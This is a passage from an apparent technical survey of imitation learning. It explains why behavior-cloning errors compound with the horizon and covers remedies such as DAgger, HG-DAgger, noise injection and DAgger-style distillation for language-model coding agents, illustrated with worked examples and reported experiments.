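Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that this can remove one of the two factors of $H$, without any help from the demonstrator during training. The method is ordinary behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, the objective that maximizes the log probability of the recorded actions. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, restate the bound. For $n$ demonstrations from a deterministic demonstrator, and a learner that chooses among $N$ possible policies, the extra cost is at most about

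$$\frac{H \ln N}{n}.$$

The reasoning is short when all $N$ policies are deterministic too. Consider a policy that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a run with probability $p$. The chance that it nevertheless matches all $n$ recorded runs is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $\exp(-pn)$. With $N$ policies to choose from, the chance that any policy this bad matches the whole record is at most $N\exp(-pn)$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ gives

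$$p = \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

The logarithmic loss rules out every policy that misses a recorded action, because such a policy gives that action probability 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The learner therefore picks a policy that matches the whole record. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that policy departs from the demonstrator in at most a fraction $p$ of new runs. It does at most $H$ worse than the demonstrator in each of those runs, so it does at most $pH$ worse on average.

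For example, a policy with 100 on-off settings has $2^{100}$ versions, so $\ln N$ is 69.3. Choosing $\delta = 0.05$ adds 3.0. With 7,230 demonstrations, $p$ is 0.01, so the extra cost is at most 1 for $H = 100$ and 2 for $H = 200$.

This agrees with the quadratic bound. If 1% of runs contain a single mistake, the error rate per step is 0.0001 when $H = 100$ and 0.00005 when $H = 200$. Putting these rates into $eH^2$ gives 1 and 2 again. Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate fixed as the task gets longer, while Foster, Block and Misra hold the number of demonstrations fixed.

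The linear bound depends on three assumptions, and human demonstrators strain all of them.

The $H\ln N/n$ bound requires a deterministic demonstrator, but a driver who takes the same bend twice will not steer identically both times. For demonstrators whose actions vary, Cao and Xie give a bound of $H\sqrt{\ln N/n}$. If $\ln N/n$ is 0.01, this bound is $0.1H$ instead of $0.01H$. Halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, rather than twice as many. Cao and Xie add that the square root is unavoidable if the demonstrator may also be suboptimal, as people usually are.

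The same policy must also apply at every step. If the learner instead fits a separate rule for each step, choosing from $N_1$ candidates each time, there are $N_1^H$ combinations. The logarithm of that number is $H \ln N_1$, so the bound becomes $H^2 \ln N_1/n$. It is quadratic in $H$ again because the learner fits each rule to only $n$ decisions, however long the runs are.

Finally, the demonstrator's policy must be among the $N$ candidates. If it is not, the fraction of runs with a mistake eventually stops falling as the amount of data grows. For example, a policy that uses only the current image cannot reproduce the pause at the drawer handle.

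Experiments suggest that this last assumption matters a great deal. Foster, Block and Misra tested their prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on Atari games, and found little dependence on the horizon. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports the opposite for similar tasks in which the learner has only partial information about the state. Even after dividing by the horizon and by the error in predicting actions, the performance gap for behavior cloning rose strongly with the horizon, while the gap for DAgger rose less. Because the learner could represent the demonstrator's policy in the earlier experiments, *To Distill or Decide?* suggests that a mismatch between learner and demonstrator, more than a shortage of data, may be the basic reason why errors compound.

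Errors in the recorded actions can be even worse. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a setting where, at each step, a random action replaces the demonstrator's intended one with probability $\eta$, and the learner tries to recover the intended policy. Even if the learner knows $\eta$ and how the random actions arise, the bound on its error contains the factor $(1-\eta)^{-H-2}$. For a task of $H = 100$ steps, this factor is 2.8 when 1% of actions are replaced and about 190 when 5% are. At 5%, fewer than 1 in 100 recorded runs contain no replaced actions.

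### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a copy can differ by a hundredth of a degree and still be nearly as good. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that imitation can nevertheless be much harder with continuous actions like this than with discrete ones, even in tasks that seem to tolerate small errors.

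Their tasks are stable, which means that the effects of a disturbance die away, like the wobble of a marble in a bowl. If two runs start in different states, or receive slightly different actions, the gap between them obeys

$$\lVert s_{t+1}-s'_{t+1}\rVert \le C\rho^t\lVert s_1-s'_1\rVert + C\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{t-k}\lVert a_k-a'_k\rVert,$$

where $\rho$ is less than 1, so that old differences count for less and less. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, describe stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. Simchowitz and colleagues assume it twice over, both for the system left alone and for the system under the demonstrator's control. The demonstrator is also deterministic, and its actions change smoothly with the state.

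Even so, for any method that returns a similarly smooth policy, the family of tasks includes at least one where the execution error is about $1.05^H$ times the error achievable on the demonstrator's states, until the execution error reaches a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for $H = 100$ and 17,000 for $H = 200$.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that a learner cannot tell apart. The state is two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the action is two numbers, $a$ and $b$. With one choice of the constants in the proof, the first system is

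$$x_{t+1} = 1.4x_t + 0.6y_t + a_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = -0.6x_t + 0.2y_t + b_t,$$

and the second is

$$x_{t+1} = -0.9x_t + 0.6y_t + a_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.2y_t + b_t.$$

In the first system, the demonstrator plays $a = -1.4x - 0.6y$ and $b = 0.6x$. In the second, it plays $a = 0.9x - 0.6y$ and $b = 0$. In both systems, $x$ becomes 0 at the next step and $y$ shrinks to a fifth of its size.

In this part of the state space, every recorded run has $x = 0$. The demonstrator's action is then $a = -0.6y$ and $b = 0$ in both systems, and the next state is also the same, so the recordings are identical. They don't show how to respond when $x$ is not 0, which is where the two demonstrators differ, since one pushes $x$ down and the other pushes it up.

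Near $x = 0$, a smooth policy that has learned the recorded actions must be roughly $a = kx - 0.6y$, where the data does not determine $k$. Each step then multiplies a small deviation in $x$ by $1.4 + k$ in the first system and by $k - 0.9$ in the second. The deviation shrinks in the first system only if $k$ is below −0.4, and in the second only if $k$ is above −0.1, so no value of $k$ works for both. The best compromise, $k = -0.25$, makes the deviation 1.15 times larger at every step in either system, so an error of 0.001 grows past 1 within 50 steps.

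Doing nothing would have been safe, because both systems are stable when left alone. In the first system, a positive $x$ drives $y$ below zero, and the term $0.6y$ then pulls $x$ back. The copied action, $-0.6y$, cancels that pull. The demonstrator can safely cancel it because the demonstrator also corrects $x$ directly, but the learner has copied only the part of the behavior that appears in the record.

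The initial deviation arises in a second region, where half of the runs start. The correct action there follows a complicated curve that the learner cannot recover exactly from a limited number of demonstrations. The demonstrator moves from this region to $x = 0$, while the learner lands slightly to one side.

A better training method does not help, because the argument concerns what the data contains and what form the policy takes. The result also covers inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning (which learns from recorded data with rewards), as long as the learner cannot interact further with the system. An engineer who knew which of the two systems was real could avoid this failure by considering only policies that keep that system stable.

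Simchowitz and colleagues also ran standard methods on a simulated version of their hard task. During one training run, the error on held-out demonstrations kept falling while the policy's performance on the task got worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system's stability kept their effects from accumulating. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary regression, and executing actions in chunks of 4 or 8 improved them further.

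### Ways out of the exponential case

The lower bound for stable systems applies to policies that are smooth, use only the current state, and add either no randomness or the same kind of randomness everywhere. Dropping any one of these restrictions makes the particular construction behind the bound fail.

A policy with a clock could use $k = -1.4$ on odd steps and $k = 0.9$ on even steps. One of these values is right for the real system, whichever it is, so $x$ reaches 0 within two steps. A policy with memory could work out which system it is in by observing how $x$ responds. A random policy could toss a coin at each step to choose between the two values. After ten steps, only about 1 run in 1,000 would still be off course, but in that run the deviation would be some 4,000 times its original size. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a broad class of random policies has such rare but large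 failures.

These tricks are too artificial to use in practice, but they help explain why some popular methods work. In a stable system, action chunking is a more natural way to limit error growth, because the policy does not react during a chunk and the system's own stability has time to reduce the error. Diffusion policies can produce the state-dependent randomness that simple policies lack, which may help even when the demonstrator has only one way of doing the task.

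None of this is enough if the system is unstable when left alone, like a broom balanced on a hand. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that some such tasks multiply the error by $2^H$, again up to a ceiling, for every policy and training method, including policies with memory. The demonstrator keeps the broom upright, so the recordings contain too little information about how to catch it when it tips. The engineer has to change the data instead. If the recorded states are spread widely enough in every direction, ordinary behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth. The next section covers ways of collecting such data.

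### Why the results do not contradict each other

In both the quadratic and linear bounds, a decision counts as correct only if the learner picks exactly the demonstrator's action. This suits chess moves or words. For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can estimate a smooth function from $n$ exact samples with an average error of only about $1/n$, but almost never output the exact value. A steering policy that is always a hundredth of a degree off has $e = 1$. The quadratic bound then allows an extra cost of $H^2$, which exceeds the maximum possible cost of a run, so the bound gives no information.

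Rounding the angles into bins makes exact matches possible again, but every rounded action differs slightly from the person's, and those differences can compound. Cao and Xie analyzed this case, which links the two sets of results. They found that the rounding error grows no faster than a power of the horizon if the system is stable and the policy is smooth in the strict sense that it chooses the same bin with high probability in two nearby states. If the policy's actions merely change gradually, the error can still grow exponentially. Bins of fixed width are fairly safe, but codes that a network learns can violate the smoothness condition even when their average rounding error is small.

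The word "error" also has several meanings in this literature. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) warns that many results use measures of training error that are not comparable, and that converting one into another often introduces an extra dependence on the horizon. Two bounds that both appear linear in the horizon may therefore give different guarantees.

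The exponential result concerns the worst task in a family, so it does not predict that every robot will fail this way. Foster, Block and Misra did not find exponential growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

### Which case applies

| Situation | How the extra cost can grow |
|---|---|
| Discrete actions, fixed error rate, no way back | With the square of the horizon |
| One mistake has a limited cost, and the error rate is low on the learner's own states | In proportion to the horizon |
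| Discrete actions, clean data, and one policy for all steps that the learner can represent | In proportion to the horizon, for a fixed number of demonstrations |
| Continuous actions, stable system, smooth policy without memory | Exponentially in the worst case |
| Continuous actions, unstable system, narrow demonstrations | Exponentially in the worst case, whatever the policy |

The type of action is usually obvious. Language-model agents choose among discrete tokens, while robots and cars mostly use continuous commands. It is harder to know whether the learner can represent the demonstrator. If held-out error stops falling as demonstrations are added, the person may be inconsistent or the policy's input may be missing something. In that case, it is safer to plan for quadratic growth.

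*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes a direct test of stability for physical systems. The engineer replays a demonstration with one action slightly changed and the later actions as recorded, then measures whether the gap between the two runs grows or shrinks. The researchers matched the size of the change to a trained policy's typical error. They repeated the test at different moments because a robot arm may be stable while it moves through open space and unstable while it pushes an object.

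How small mistakes grow can depend on the kind of command the policy outputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a policy outputs target positions, a fast low-level controller steers the robot toward each target and makes the combined system stable. This may partly explain why Chi and colleagues got better results with positions than with velocities.

If the policy can run safely, for example in a simulator, the engineer can also measure the growth by running it for $H$ steps and then for $2H$. An extra cost that doubles suggests linear growth, and one that quadruples suggests quadratic growth. The runs have to be short enough that most have not yet failed. In the worked example where the policy cannot recover from a mistake, going from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the cost by 3.9, but going from 3,000 to 6,000 multiplies it by only 2.4, because by then nearly every run has failed.

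## Training on the situations the learner gets itself into

A policy trained only on good driving has no examples of how to recover from the edge of the lane. The most direct remedy is to let the learner drive, see where it ends up, and ask the demonstrator what to do there.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, works in rounds. In the first round the demonstrator does the task alone and the engineer fits a policy to the record, as in behavior cloning. In each later round $i$, the engineer runs a mixture of the two:

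$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat{\pi}_i$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator, $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the latest version of the learner, and $\beta_i$ is the probability that the computer carries out the demonstrator's action instead of the learner's. The computer makes this choice independently at every step. Whichever of them acts, the demonstrator gives the correct action for every state the run visits. The engineer adds these answers to the earlier data, retrains the learner on all of it, lowers $\beta$ and starts the next round. After the last round, the engineer keeps the version that does best in validation.

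Suppose a driver records ten one-minute drives, which give 6,000 pairs. In 30 of them, the car is within 30 centimeters of a line. For the second round, the engineer sets $\beta = 0.5$ and runs five more drives. The learner makes about 1,500 of the 3,000 decisions, but the driver supplies a steering angle for all 3,000. The learner's mistakes bring the car that close to a line in 400 of the new pairs. The training set now has 9,000 pairs, and the 430 near a line make up 4.8% of it, up from 0.5%. In the third round, with $\beta = 0.25$, the learner makes about 2,250 of the next 3,000 decisions.

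Letting the demonstrator make some of the decisions keeps a poor early policy from spending a whole round in a ditch, where the demonstrator's answers would be of little use once the policy had improved. But it also hides some of the learner's mistakes, because the learner rarely drifts as far as it would alone. With $\beta = 0.5$ and ten decisions a second, the chance that the learner makes all ten decisions in a given second is only about 1 in 1,000. The theory only requires the average of the $\beta_i$ to approach zero over the rounds. Ross and colleagues report that the simplest schedule, in which the demonstrator acts alone in the first round and the learner acts alone in all the others, often works best in practice.

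### Why the rounds converge

Retraining changes the policy, which changes the states it visits, so the engineer might seem to be chasing a moving target. Ross and colleagues deal with this by borrowing from online learning, the study of algorithms that must keep making choices while the data changes. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average penalty for policy $\pi$ on the states collected in round $i$, and take the simple schedule, in which the learner collects those states alone. A "no-regret" algorithm is one that guarantees

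$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat{\pi}_i) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N,$$

where $\gamma_N$ shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds, $N$, grows. Retraining on all the data so far is such an algorithm if the penalty is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward like a bowl.

The left side is the average error of the learner's versions, each measured on the states that version reached. At least one version has an error no higher than this average, so its error on its own states is at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$, where $\varepsilon_N$, the first term on the right, is the error of the best single policy on the data from all rounds. The error on the learner's own states is the $e'$ that behavior cloning could not control. Putting this limit on $e'$ into the recoverability bound gives an extra cost of at most about $uH\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant.

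The guarantee assumes convex penalties, which neural networks do not have, and the number of rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to $uH$, while the experiments below use five rounds or fewer. More importantly, $\varepsilon_N$ is small only if some policy can fit the demonstrator's answers everywhere the learner has been. Collecting more answers does not help if the camera image doesn't contain what the driver is reacting to.

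Osa and colleagues add that the engineer need not retrain on all the data each time. Any no-regret method works, including ordinary gradient descent on each new batch, which is how most engineers already train large networks.

### People give poor answers when they are not in control

DAgger assumes that the demonstrator's answers are equally good whether the demonstrator or the learner is driving. This is reasonable when the demonstrator is a program, but a person at a steering wheel depends on feeling the car respond, so their answers may be worse when the learner is driving.

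Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that when $\beta = 0$, the person's steering has no effect. A driver who turns the wheel slightly and sees no response turns it further, so the computer may record a much sharper turn than the driver would have made in a working car. When $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the steering works on only some steps, which feels like a delay in the controls. People are sensitive to such delays and change how they steer. Kelly and colleagues compare this to pilots who overcorrect an aircraft until it swings from side to side. They also point out that switching between two stable controllers can produce an unstable system.

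Raising $\beta$ gives the person more control but makes the data more like the data used in plain behavior cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a good compromise always exists. Testing values of $\beta$ on a real car is also slow and dangerous.

*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that even a skilled person's answers can be inconsistent when that person acts partly from memory. DAgger makes this worse because the person did not choose the actions that led to the state they are asked about, and may have no plan in progress.

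These problems arise mostly when people have to judge actions quickly. Someone reviewing a program's chess moves or draft emails can stop and think about each one, but nobody can choose ten steering angles a second with that much care for a car that someone else is driving.

### Letting the person take over

HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated") replaces the coin toss with the person's judgment. The learner drives until the person thinks the car is getting into trouble. The person then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control. If $g(s)$ is 1 when the person considers state $s$ unsafe and 0 otherwise, the combined policy is

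$$\pi_i(s) = g(s)\,\pi^*(s) + \big(1-g(s)\big)\,\hat{\pi}_i(o),$$

where the learner has only the observation $o$. The computer records actions only while the person has control. Every recorded action is therefore one that the person carried out and felt the effect of, and nearly all of them show a recovery.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a car parked in a randomly chosen lane about every 30 meters. The policy had to weave between the cars, using seven measurements, such as the distance to the next obstacle in each lane, to set the steering angle and speed. All three methods started with the same policy, cloned from 10,000 recorded actions, and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. For DAgger, $\beta$ started at 0.85 and fell by 15% each round, so the learner was making a little over half of the decisions by the last round.

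In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavior cloning, with fewer collisions and fewer departures from the road per meter. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the person's answers got worse as the learner took more control, though they did not measure this separately. In HG-DAgger's final round, they could not collect the full 2,000 actions because the policy no longer needed enough rescuing. The evaluation used only eight obstacle arrangements, so the ranking of the methods on this task is more reliable than the size of the differences between them. They also trained policies with a real car, which drove among simulated obstacles with a safety driver on board.

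The method depends on a person who can recognize danger and react in time, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where people cannot. It also leaves a gap in the data. If the car begins to drift at one moment and the driver grabs the wheel a second later, the record starts at the later moment, so it shows how to get out of trouble but not the small correction that would have avoided it. And since nobody labels the states where the learner keeps control, DAgger's guarantee does not carry over directly. (HG-DAgger also estimates the policy's uncertainty, which a later section takes up as a way of deciding when to call for help.)

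### Disturbing the demonstrator

An engineer can also push the demonstrator off course instead of letting the learner make mistakes. In driving, for example, a computer adds a small random amount to each of the driver's steering commands. The car drifts and the driver corrects it, so the recorded data contains many examples of recovery. The driver stays in control throughout, so a partly trained policy never drives the car while the data is being collected.

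The difficulty is deciding how hard to push. If the disturbances are too small, they don't reach the states that the learner will reach, and if they are too large, they spoil the demonstration. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, choose the size to match the learner's own errors. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) sets out the reasoning. The covariate shift over a run of $H$ steps is at most

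$$H\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tau\mid\pi_\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\tau\mid\pi^*,\sigma^2)\big)},$$

where $p(\tau\mid\pi_\theta)$ is the distribution of runs the learner produces, $p(\tau\mid\pi^*,\sigma^2)$ is the distribution of runs the disturbed demonstrator produces, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Making the disturbed runs resemble the learner's runs lowers the bound. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best variance $\sigma^2$ is the average squared difference between the learner's actions and the demonstrator's. A policy that is typically 2 degrees off calls for noise with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. DART estimates this from the disturbed demonstrations, so the learner doesn't have to run.

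Laskey and colleagues had people teach a Toyota robot to grasp objects in clutter, and DART performed 62% better on average than behavior cloning. They also compared DART with DAgger on simulated walking and running tasks, with a program as the demonstrator. On difficult tasks such as Humanoid, which simulates a human body, DART's disturbances reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5% during training, while the policies that DAgger had to run earned 80% less than the demonstrator and would make a real robot fall often.

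Zhang and colleagues found that even the matching step may be unnecessary. They add noise of a fixed size, equally in all directions, to part of the demonstrations, leave the rest undisturbed, and collect everything at once. They prove that this works even in unstable systems like the broom balanced on a hand. A policy's mistakes affect the world only through its actions, so noise added to the actions pushes the system in the same directions as the mistakes would. It pushes furthest in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest, which is where the learner most needs examples.

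The two systems from the previous section show the effect. Their recordings were identical because $x$ was always 0. If noise moves $x$ to 0.1, the demonstrator's first action changes by −0.14 in one system and +0.09 in the other, so the learner can immediately tell the systems apart.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when half of the runs are disturbed, the factor linking training error to the error in a real run grows only in proportion to the horizon. The proof requires a smooth system and a demonstrator who can recover from small disturbances.

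The computer has to record the command the demonstrator gave, before adding the noise. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, training on the noisy commands was catastrophic, while training on the clean ones improved performance. The training data should also include undisturbed runs, because noise shifts the whole path slightly, and a policy trained only on disturbed runs never learns exactly where the normal path is. With both measures in place, a single round of data collection did about as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and was more reliable than either on Humanoid.

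The demonstrators in those experiments were trained policies, which respond to a disturbance at the next step. A person reacts more slowly, so the first few actions recorded after each push would show the driver steering as if nothing had happened, and the learner would copy those actions too. DART's grasping result suggests that people can still provide useful data this way. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in every direction may not suit highly dexterous robots.

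### Altering the record afterward

When the demonstrator has left or nobody can safely disturb the task, the engineer can only alter the existing demonstrations, as Pomerleau did with ALVINN's camera images.

The common shortcut is to add noise to the recorded observations and leave the actions unchanged. This teaches the policy to ignore small differences in its input rather than correct them. If the arm starts 2 centimeters too far left and the policy repeats the recorded movement, the arm will also end 2 centimeters too far left.

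Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, propose a small change, which they call PARS. Their policies plan 20 steps at a time. During training, the computer shifts the robot's recorded joint positions, speeds and gripper reading by a random amount $\epsilon$ and asks for a new plan, but it compares only steps 11 to 20 of that plan with the demonstration:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\big(f_\theta(o_t),\,\mathbf{a}_t\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big([f_\theta(o_t+\epsilon)]_{11:20},\,[\mathbf{a}_t]_{11:20}\big)$$

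Here $f_\theta(o_t)$ is the plan, $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the recorded sequence of 20 actions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The first term is ordinary behavior cloning. The second lets the policy use the first ten steps in any way that returns the arm to the demonstrated path by step 11. The comparison uses the joint positions that the planned movements add up to, so a plan that just repeats the recorded movements from the wrong starting point scores badly.

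Park and Lee tested six kinds of policy on 51 simulated robot-arm tasks, using 100 program-generated demonstrations of each task. PARS raised the average success rate of all six, by between 6.7 and 11.8 percentage points. The best policy went from 58.8% to 68.2%. Ordinary noise on the observations changed the averages by between −3.1 and +3.2 points. When Park and Lee started the policies from off-course states, four of the six planned paths back toward the demonstrated positions, and the two based on diffusion drifted away more slowly than they did without PARS.

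The size of the gain is less certain. For PARS, Park and Lee report the best setting for each task, and each score comes from 50 runs. With a true success rate of 58%, chance alone can shift a score by about 7 points in either direction, so picking the best of several settings would raise the average somewhat even if none of them helped. The policies also received exact measurements instead of camera images. Finally, the method moves only the robot, so if the arm is holding a cup, the arm shifts while the cup stays where it was, which cannot happen in reality. Pomerleau's geometric method avoided this problem because moving the camera moved everything in view.

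### Adversarial imitation

A learner can also practice without a demonstrator if it has somewhere safe to make mistakes. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. It trains two networks against each other, the learner and a discriminator, $D$. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. The learner acts in a simulator and receives a reward of $-\ln D(s,a)$ at each step, so its reward is higher when its behavior looks more like the demonstrator's.

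If the learner and the driver contribute equal amounts of data, the ideal discriminator compares how often each produces a given pair. Suppose that drifting along the edge of the lane makes up 4% of the learner's driving and 0.5% of the driver's. Then $D = 4/4.5 = 0.89$, and the reward is 0.12. Something both do equally often has $D = 0.5$ and a reward of 0.69. Reinforcement learning maximizes the total reward over the run, so the learner discovers that steering back to the middle increases its reward, although no demonstration shows how to do it.

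GAIL can thus turn a few demonstrations of good driving into a policy that recovers from mistakes. But it needs a very large number of practice runs, which usually requires a simulator accurate enough for the policy to work in reality. Training two networks against each other is also known to be unstable. The lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues do not apply to GAIL, because its learner interacts with the system.

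### Software agents with a larger model as demonstrator

DAgger suits language-model agents well because they take many steps and the demonstrator can be a larger model, which can give good answers without controlling the agent.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software projects. The demonstrator was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. At each turn, such as searching the files, editing the code or running a test, a weighted random draw decided which model acted. The larger model gave its own answer at every turn, whichever model acted. There were five rounds of 512 tasks.

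Li and colleagues also tried a version based on AggreVaTe, a relative of DAgger that Ross and Bagnell published in 2014. In this version the small model makes the first part of the run, up to 40 turns, and the large model finishes it. (The original AggreVaTe also estimates how much each action would cost if the demonstrator took over afterward, so that training can treat expensive mistakes as worse than cheap ones. Li and colleagues kept only the handover.)

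The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. This benchmark is now too easy for the strongest models, so the figures are useful only for comparing training methods.

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Behavior cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
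| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The next-best method was on-policy distillation, in which the small model acts alone and is trained to bring its word probabilities closer to the larger model's. DAgger beat it by 3.9 points with one small model and 3.6 with the other. Li and colleagues could run 466 of the 500 tasks, so these leads amount to about 18 and 17 tasks. A single lead of that size could be partly luck, but it appears with both small models.

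The comparison with behavior cloning is less even. Cloning used only the 684 runs in which the larger model's solution passed the tests, while DAgger collected up to 2,560 runs and kept all those that ended with a valid submission. Some of DAgger's lead may therefore come from having more data. Li and colleagues separately compared the two methods on 100 of the tasks, using matched amounts of data for the smaller model. DAgger reached 26%, while cloning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

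They also measured covariate shift directly by letting each trained agent work alone and calculating how far its word probabilities were from the larger model's in the situations it reached. For cloning, this distance fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 as training went on. For DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the success rates, because it shows the cloned agent getting worse specifically in its own situations.

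Surprisingly, the small model never had much control. The probability that the larger model acted, $\beta$, started at 1.0 and fell only to 0.6, so even in the last round the small model took just 40% of the turns and had a 1% chance of taking any given five in a row. The AggreVaTe version let the small model act alone for much longer and did worse. A modest number of the learner's mistakes, in runs that a competent demonstrator keeps on track, may be more useful for training than long stretches of failure.

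Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervene even less in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*. A 7-billion-parameter model attempts a problem alone. If it fails, a 72-billion-parameter model finds the earliest mistake and replaces that one step, and the small model continues from there. Most problems that needed help needed only one correction. After training on the corrected runs, the small model averaged 46.1 on eight reasoning benchmarks, against 43.0 for behavior cloning with the same number of tasks. Adding rewards raised this further, as a later section explains. The method resembles HG-DAgger, but the larger model has a great advantage over a human driver because it can read the whole attempt and restart it from the exact step that went wrong.

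### Two tasks that stayed at zero

Chandok and Park (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, report a case where DAgger did not help. They trained a model to label scientific images by clicking through an on-screen interface. The model learned by copying a program that imitates human annotators, including their mistakes and corrections. It learned several of the nine tasks well, but on two others, tracking whole animals and tracking their limbs through a video, it never completed an example correctly. These two tasks take 200 to 660 clicks each, so compounding error was an obvious possible cause.

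Chandok and Park ran 50 examples of each task with $\beta = 0.1$, so the model made 90% of the clicks. A program supplied the correct clicks, and they retrained the model on data that was about one-quarter new. The success rate on both tasks stayed at 0%, and the retrained model placed no markers in 60 test runs. Chandok and Park conclude that the tasks are fundamentally difficult and that compounding error did not cause the failures.

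The experiment is too small to support that much. It was one round of DAgger, with little data and a learner that was failing completely. A model that never places its first marker spends nearly all its time in the same useless situations, so 50 such runs contain few examples of the later stages. Ross and colleagues introduced $\beta$ to avoid this problem, and Li and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.6 or above. Animal tracking is also possible for a model. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model that also received a text description of the current state, completed 53.1% of the examples, though none of the limb-tracking ones.

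In another, more informative measurement, Chandok and Park gave the model the correct history up to a certain point and had it predict only the next click. In limb tracking, 37.1% of its markers landed within 5 pixels of the right place, compared with 97.4% in the easiest task. Covariate shift cannot explain the errors in this test, because the situations came straight from the demonstrations.

### Testing for covariate shift

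An engineer can use the same comparison to decide whether to collect corrections at all. The engineer measures the same error twice, once on held-out demonstrations and once on states the policy reached itself. For the second measurement, the engineer runs the policy a few times, picks a few hundred of the states it reached, and asks the demonstrator what to do in each.

| Error on held-out demonstrations | Error on the learner's own states | Likely problem |
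|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Covariate shift, so corrections should help |
| High | High | The policy has not learned the task even in familiar situations |
| Low | Low, but runs still fail | Rare mistakes that are very costly, or a demonstrator whose actions don't lead to success |

In the second case, which includes limb tracking, the engineer should first check the inputs, the size of the network, the amount of data and the consistency of the demonstrator. Li and colleagues' cloned agent is closer to the first case, because its distance from the larger model grew in situations the agent got itself into, and training on such situations kept that distance down.

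The second measurement needs a separate check when the demonstrators are human, because people answer less reliably when they are not in control. The engineer can replay some of the driver's recorded drives, ask the driver for steering angles in the same way, and compare the answers with how the driver steered at the time. If the answers are off by 3 degrees even on these drives, a 3-degree error on the learner's states is not evidence that the learner steers badly.

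It also helps to have the demonstrator take over in some of the states where the learner got into trouble. If the demonstrator can usually bring the car back, the learner can learn that recovery. Otherwise, the recoverability parameter $u$ is large at that point, and the corrections have to come from earlier in the run.

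## Checking whether the policy relies on the right information

Corrections give the learner examples of unfamiliar situations. They help less when the policy reacts to the wrong part of its input, or when the driver was reacting to something that wasn't recorded. A policy can have either problem and still have low error on held-out demonstrations.

### The brake light

Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A camera films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is on in almost every frame in which the driver is braking, so a network can predict braking from the light alone. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so a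 policy that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking. A network trained with the dashboard covered would have to use what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and would drive better despite having less information.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the fault in MountainCar (a car that must rock its way up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games, using trained programs as demonstrators. In the "confounded" version of each task, the learner also received the demonstrator's previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. In the comparison version, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no symbol. Both kinds of policy reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, and in Pong the confounded one had the lower error. But when the policies were run on the tasks, the confounded ones needed many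 more training demonstrations to earn the same reward as the comparison policies, or never earned it.

The same pattern appears in a driving experiment from Wang, Devin and colleagues' *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019). They trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the demonstrator. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the results for two policies that differed only in whether they received the car's recent positions.

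| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
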